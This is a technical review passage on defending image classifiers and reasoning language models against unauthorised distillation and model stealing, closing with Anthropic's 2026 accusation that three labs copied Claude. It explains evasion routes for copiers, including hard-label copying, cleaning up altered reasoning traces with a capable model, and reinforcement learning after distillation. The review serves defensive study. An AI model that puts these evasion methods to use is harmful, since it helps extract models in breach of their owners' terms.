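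Defences that change only the less likely answers can't prevent copying from the top label alone. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) presents a defence that worked extremely well on CIFAR-100 when the attacker copied full probabilities, but poorly when the attacker copied only the top class, because the defence rarely changed that class. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes an attack that needs neither the original images nor the probabilities. In tests reported in *D-ADD* (2025), this attack completely evaded defences that do not try to detect suspicious queries.

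Ye and colleagues' own results support this. One of their seven attacks, Knockoff Nets, trains a student on the teacher's answers to images the attacker sends. Students trained this way from the new teachers reached 60.58% to 66.89% accuracy on CIFAR-100. These results count as failures because label smoothing on the original images gave 72% to 79%, but an attacker with no labels might otherwise get only 1%, by guessing among 100 classes. The 66.89%, from a VGG16 teacher and a small VGG student, was higher than the same attack achieved against any of the seven earlier defences.

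The new teacher's outputs may also vary more on new pictures than on its training images, because the loss reduces variation only on the training images. Müller and colleagues saw this with label smoothing, where a class that formed a very tight cluster in the training set spread out in the validation set. A hacker with clean pictures could then get the label and some of the extra information that the training was meant to remove.

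## 2025 to 2026: hiding the authorised network or altering its answers

A hacker who holds the authorised network's weights can look inside it, choose any temperature and run it on any image. Several defences from 2025 and 2026 give the hacker less information. One keeps the network secret and produces images that only this network can read. The others let outsiders query a model but change its answers.

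### Noise that the authorised network's first layer barely registers

In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang and colleagues consider a network that is already trained. A hospital might want its partner's network to diagnose new scans but worry that someone will intercept them and run a different network on them. UGEs wouldn't help, because they only disrupt training. Instead, the hospital could add noise to each scan, chosen so that it barely affects the partner's network but makes other networks fail. The researchers call images altered this way non-transferable examples.

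The method relies on a network's first layer being linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of input values. For example, one network's first layer might only add two neighbouring pixel values, while another's subtracts the second value from the first. Pixel values of 6 and 5 give a sum of 11 and a difference of 1. If the hospital adds 4 to the first pixel and subtracts 4 from the second, the values become 10 and 1. The sum is still 11, but the difference is now 9.

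Real first layers offer much more room for this. The one in ResNet-50 looks at patches of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 147 values, and computes 64 outputs from them. There must therefore be at least 83 independent directions in which a patch can change without any effect on the outputs. Singular value decomposition finds these directions, along with others that have only a small effect. It splits the layer's weight matrix into three:

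$$W=U\,S\,V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the input, all at right angles to each other. The diagonal entries of $S$, called singular values, measure how strongly the layer responds to each direction. The hospital then takes these steps:

1. It selects all directions whose singular value is at most a small threshold $\tau$.
2. For every image, it draws a random number for each selected direction.
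3. It multiplies the directions by their random numbers, adds them up and scales the result to the strength it wants.
4. It adds this noise to the image.

The hospital needs the weights of the partner's first layer, but it doesn't have to train anything or know which other networks exist. The decomposition took 1.8 milliseconds for ResNet-50, and adding the noise took about 0.11 milliseconds per image. The noise is much stronger than in UGEs, and Wang and colleagues want the images to be unreadable to people too, so doctors would have to work with the originals.

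### Two bounds and a test on five networks

Wang and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits the harm to the authorised network, whose first-layer outputs change by at most $\tau$ times the length of the noise. The noise is random, so they prove that this limit holds with high probability.

The second bound gives a minimum for how much more another network's first layer changes than the authorised network's. This minimum grows with the strength of the noise and with the overlap between the directions the authorised network ignores and those the other network responds to. If both networks ignore the same directions, the bound guarantees nothing.

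Both bounds concern the size of a change, and a large change does not always produce a wrong answer. To extend the bounds from the first layer to the final outputs, the researchers also have to assume that the authorised network's later layers don't amplify the change too much and that the other network's later layers don't shrink it too much. In ResNet-50, the patches also overlap, and the first bound holds for each patch separately but not necessarily for the whole image. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments.

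In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues made a set of noisy images for each of five networks and ran all five networks on each set. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column for each dataset gives the best accuracy among the four networks the images were not made for.

| Authorised network | ImageNet: clean | With noise | Best other network | CIFAR-10: clean | With noise | Best other network |
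|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 13.6 |
| ViT-B | 81.6 | 81.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 12.1 |
| SwinV2-T | 80.9 | 71.7 | 12.9 | 96.1 | 88.4 | 20.6 |
| DeiT-B | 79.9 | 79.3 | 1.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 9.8 |
| MambaVision-T | 82.4 | 81.0 | 5.8 | 96.9 | 94.5 | 17.6 |

Except for SwinV2-T, the authorised networks lost very little accuracy, while most unauthorised networks fell to about the level of guessing. Networks with the same architecture as the authorised one but different weights scored at most 1.2% on ImageNet and 21.0% on CIFAR-10. The method also worked on models that answer questions about images. The authorised InternVL3 answered 72.6% of questions correctly, compared with 72.7% on clean images, while the unauthorised Qwen2.5-VL fell from 78.8% to 18.3%.

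The noise is sensitive to ordinary image compression. When the researchers saved the CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at quality 75, the authorised ViT-B got only 68.4% of them right, so a hospital would need to send its scans in a format that preserves them exactly.

### Retraining and copying

A hacker could try to train a network on the noisy images. To test this, Wang and colleagues assumed the hacker had clean, labelled CIFAR-10 images and could add the same kind of noise to any number of them. They fine-tuned five pretrained networks on the noisy images with the correct labels. All five had accuracies between 10.3% and 11.2% on noisy test images, where guessing gives 10%. One of the five had the same architecture as the authorised ViT-B, and training it ten times as long made no difference.

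This failure is surprisingly complete, given that the images clearly still contain the information. The authorised network classified 96.2% of them correctly in this test. The other networks failed to learn which directions to ignore. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who estimated those directions could reduce the noise without the authorised network, and might then regain some accuracy. They do not report testing this, so the result mainly shows that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't work.

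Non-transferable examples depend on keeping the authorised network secret, whereas Ye and Wang allow the hacker to have it. Anyone with the network's weights can run it on the images, and the first layer is enough to work out where the noise is. The hospital must have access to that layer, so the partner has to trust the hospital with part of the network.

No test, including those in the appendices, lets a hacker query the authorised network and train on its answers. Wang and colleagues mention queries only as a way for owners, and perhaps hackers, to estimate the directions without seeing the weights. But query access would also allow ordinary distillation on clean pictures, as with UGEs. The student would work on ordinary scans, though probably not on the hospital's noisy ones.

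Non-transferable examples can't simply replace UGEs either. Their noise depends on the weights of the network's first layer, and a partner that still has to train its network would change those weights.

### Antidistillation sampling

An owner who does let outsiders query a model can alter its answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the text is complete. A copier collects these texts, called reasoning traces, and trains a student to predict them token by token. Unlike Ye and Wang's hacker, this copier never sees the probabilities.

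Antidistillation sampling shifts the draw towards tokens that are still plausible but bad for a student to learn from:

$$\hat p(y)\ \propto\ p(y)\,e^{\lambda\,\Delta(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the model's probability for token $y$, $\Delta(y)$ estimates how much that token would harm a student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. With $\lambda=0$, the model generates text as usual.

The owner doesn't know the copier's student, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, to estimate the harm. Let $\phi$ be the proxy's weights and $g$ the gradient of its loss on some task that the owner wants to protect. If the proxy trained on token $y$, its weights would move in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. To a first approximation, its loss on the task would then change in proportion to the inner product of that direction and $g$. Computing a separate direction for each of tens of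 thousands of tokens would take far too long. However, the same inner product is also the rate at which the log-probability of $y$ changes when the weights move along $g$. The owner can therefore get it for all tokens at once from two slightly altered copies of the proxy:

$$\Delta(y)=\frac{\log p_{\phi+\varepsilon g}(y)-\log p_{\phi-\varepsilon g}(y)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The first copy is slightly worse at the task than the proxy, and the second is slightly better. A token becomes more likely if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better one does.

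Increasing $\lambda$ also makes the model's own text worse, but *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the students deteriorate faster. At the same teacher accuracy, they learned substantially less from these traces than from traces the teacher sampled at a higher temperature, which is the simplest way to make text less useful.

Teacher accuracy leaves out much of the harm to honest users, who also receive the altered text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence must also keep the reasoning fluent and usable. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) applied antidistillation sampling to Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They found that 10.4% of the responses got stuck in repetition and 19.5% contained no final answer. The two extra models the method uses also slowed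 generation from 21.5 to 14.6 tokens per second.

The damage to the student may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the method at three strengths on a student with half a billion parameters. It concludes that such defences fail if the student is then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

### ADS-C: different probabilities, same top answer

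*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to image classifiers. In its experiments, the copier has clean, unlabelled images. It sends each image to the classifier once, gets back all the class probabilities, and trains a student to match them using the KL divergence at temperature 1.

The original method worked poorly for classifiers. At a strength of 0.5 on CIFAR-100, it lowered the teacher's accuracy by 12.2 points and the student's by only 5.9. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to variation in the teacher's confidence. For most images, the raw score of the top class is far ahead of the next, but for 13.4% of the CIFAR-100 images the lead is less than 1. The added term ignores the size of the lead, so it overturns the close decisions first. An honest user then gets a wrong answer, while the student's training target barely changes because two almost equal probabilities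 have swapped places.

Suppose the chest X-ray has scores of 8 for pneumonia, 4 for tuberculosis and 0 for a broken rib, and $\Delta$ is 0, 1 and 10. At a strength of 0.5, the scores become 8, 4.5 and 5, and the diagnosis is still pneumonia. At a strength of 1, they become 8, 5 and 10, and the diagnosis changes to a broken rib. The threshold is a strength of 0.8, where the rib's score reaches 8 and equals pneumonia's. An owner can calculate this threshold for many images to predict how much a given strength will reduce accuracy. On the two CIFAR datasets, the predictions were within about two points of the measured drop in accuracy.

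ADS-C uses the threshold to limit the strength for each image separately:

$$\lambda(x)=\min\left(\lambda,\ \min_{j}\frac{z_t-z_j-m}{\Delta_j-\Delta_t}\right)$$

Here $z_t$ is the top class's score, and the inner minimum runs over all classes $j$ that gain on it. The constant $m$, set to 0.05, is the lead that the top class keeps. If the lead was already smaller than $m$, the strength is zero. In the X-ray example, tuberculosis would allow a strength of 3.95 but the broken rib only 0.795, so ADS-C uses 0.795. The top answer never changes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

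The next table gives test accuracies, in per cent, at a requested strength of 3. The students in the last column trained only on the classifier's top answer for each image.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student, unaltered probabilities | Student, ADS-C | Student, top answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70 | 81.44 | 51.80 | 81.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23 | 47.34 | 29.95 | 47.01 |
| TinyImageNet | 80.07 | 47.84 | 34.51 | not reported |

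The original method would have had to lower the teacher's score by 22 to 33 points to do the same damage. These tests favour the defence in one respect, because the owner's proxy always had the same architecture as the copier's student.

More seriously, a copier who discards the altered probabilities and keeps the top answers does about as well as with no defence (last column of the table). Ullah and Khojasteh say the defence reverses the incentive to copy probabilities, which is true, but it hardly deters anyone from copying the classifier. They also tried applying it at full strength to a random tenth of the images, even when that changed the top answer. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the accuracy of the student trained on top answers to 38.5%, but honest users lost 6.4 points of accuracy.

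ADS-C can mislead honest users even when the top answer stays the same. In the X-ray example, the original probabilities were 0.98 for pneumonia, 0.02 for tuberculosis and almost zero for a broken rib. ADS-C changes them to 0.50, 0.02 and 0.48. Someone who reads only the diagnosis won't notice, but a doctor who looks at the probabilities would think a broken rib almost as likely as pneumonia. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge this drawback for applications that use the full probabilities.

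### When softer answers help a copier

Ullah and Khojasteh also tested having the owner raise only the temperature. At a temperature of 4, the student's accuracy rose by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.6 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 1.0 point at a temperature of 4 and by 6.5 at a temperature of 12.

The amount of softening doesn't explain the difference. At a temperature of 10, the CIFAR-10 teacher's median confidence was 0.42, the same as the CIFAR-100 teacher's at a temperature of 4, but the CIFAR-10 student lost 5.2 points. The researchers conclude that softening helps if the teacher's wrong-class probabilities contain useful information and otherwise only blurs the label. Before softening, the CIFAR-10 teacher typically assigned less than a millionth of the probability to all the wrong classes combined.

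These results suggest that a hacker facing the undistillation loss may gain little from raising the temperature on CIFAR-10, but more on CIFAR-100. The comparison is indirect, though, because the teachers here were trained on clean images in the ordinary way.

The assessment of ADS-C also changes, because a copier who receives precise, unaltered probabilities can soften them without the owner's help. Without the defence, the student on CIFAR-100 could therefore have reached about 52%. Compared with that, a copier who responds to ADS-C by switching to top answers loses about 5 points on CIFAR-100, and still nothing on CIFAR-10.

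Altered answers might be a better defence against a hacker who has only protected images. The top answers mostly repeat the published labels, and ADS-C would distort the rest of the output. But the distorted outputs still differ from image to image, so the student could still learn some of the content from them. Nobody seems to have tested protected images and altered answers together, and the combination would also require the partner to keep the network's weights secret.

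### Rewriting the reasoning

A language model's final answer is much less useful to a copier than a classifier's top answer, because a student learns mostly from the reasoning. An owner can therefore leave the answer unchanged and make the reasoning harder to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a second language model rewrite each reasoning trace before the user sees it.

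The researchers found the instruction for the rewriting model by automated search. A language model proposed several instructions, the researchers scored each by how much it reduced the accuracy of three proxy students, and the model then used the scores to propose better instructions. The winning instruction was to put the reasoning in obscure, formal and highly technical language.

In the main experiments, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriting model had 120 billion. Rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The table gives three students' percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems.

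| Student | GSM8K: original traces | Rewritten | Answers only | MATH: original traces | Rewritten | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

These drops are much larger than those most defences for image classifiers achieved, and the copier can't avoid them by training only on the answers. In five of the six cases, students trained on answers alone did even worse than students trained on the rewritten traces.

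The effect depends partly on the size of the rewriting model. When that model had 7 billion parameters, the same as the teacher, the Llama-3.2-3B student still reached 30.2% on GSM8K, and the teacher's accuracy fell slightly, to 88.1%. An owner with a 120-billion-parameter model would probably offer that model to its customers instead of a smaller one. When Ma and colleagues used a model of this size as both teacher and rewriter, the teacher's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%, and the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%.

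The rewritten traces also stayed more readable than those from antidistillation sampling. Another language model rated the traces for coherence, naturalness and readability on a scale from 1 to 5. The original traces averaged 4.01, the rewritten ones 3.83, and those from antidistillation sampling 2.71. But the stated aim of the instruction is to make the reasoning unclear to non-specialists, who include many honest users.

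### Changing the style for suspected copiers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay aim to spare honest users entirely by altering the model's reasoning only for users whom the owner suspects of copying. The altered reasoning has four styles: terse notes, an irrelevant digression before the solution, a wrong first attempt that the model then corrects, and heavy jargon.

The system produces a style by changing the values that pass between the model's layers as it writes. To find the change for each style, the researchers had the Gemma model answer 200 questions plainly and then in that style, and averaged these values over each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction that corresponds to the style. When a suspected copier sends a question, the system adds this direction to the values, scaled to their size. This takes almost no extra time and needs no proxy. The system varies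 the style from one request to the next.

The effect was modest. On GSM8K, with all four styles mixed, the accuracy of three students fell by 9% to just over 11%, and that of a stronger student, Qwen3-8B, fell by 6% to 7%. The teacher's accuracy hardly changed. The digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32%, which suggests that a different mix could work better. In a direct comparison on GSM8K, the method did about as much damage as antidistillation sampling after the researchers removed broken responses from the training data.

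A copier can also clean up the text before training. An older paraphrasing program didn't help the students, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that a capable language model undid much of the damage. This casts doubt on the rewriting defence as well. Ma and colleagues found it robust to paraphrasing, but they used a simple paraphrasing program, and their winning instruction produces text very similar to the jargon style, which became easy to learn from again after a capable model cleaned it up.

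The method also needs a reliable way to spot copiers, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but do not build. When they altered half of the responses or fewer, the students did about as well as without any defence. The students did markedly worse only when they altered at least three quarters of the responses.

### The reported copying of Claude

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service. Anthropic notes that leading laboratories also routinely and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

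VentureBeat reports that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. According to the same report, Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, which rewriting and restyling are meant to protect. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and TechInformed found that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time it published its article. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

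The figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so a copier is hard to spot. Anthropic says it nevertheless detected MiniMax's campaign in progress, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.
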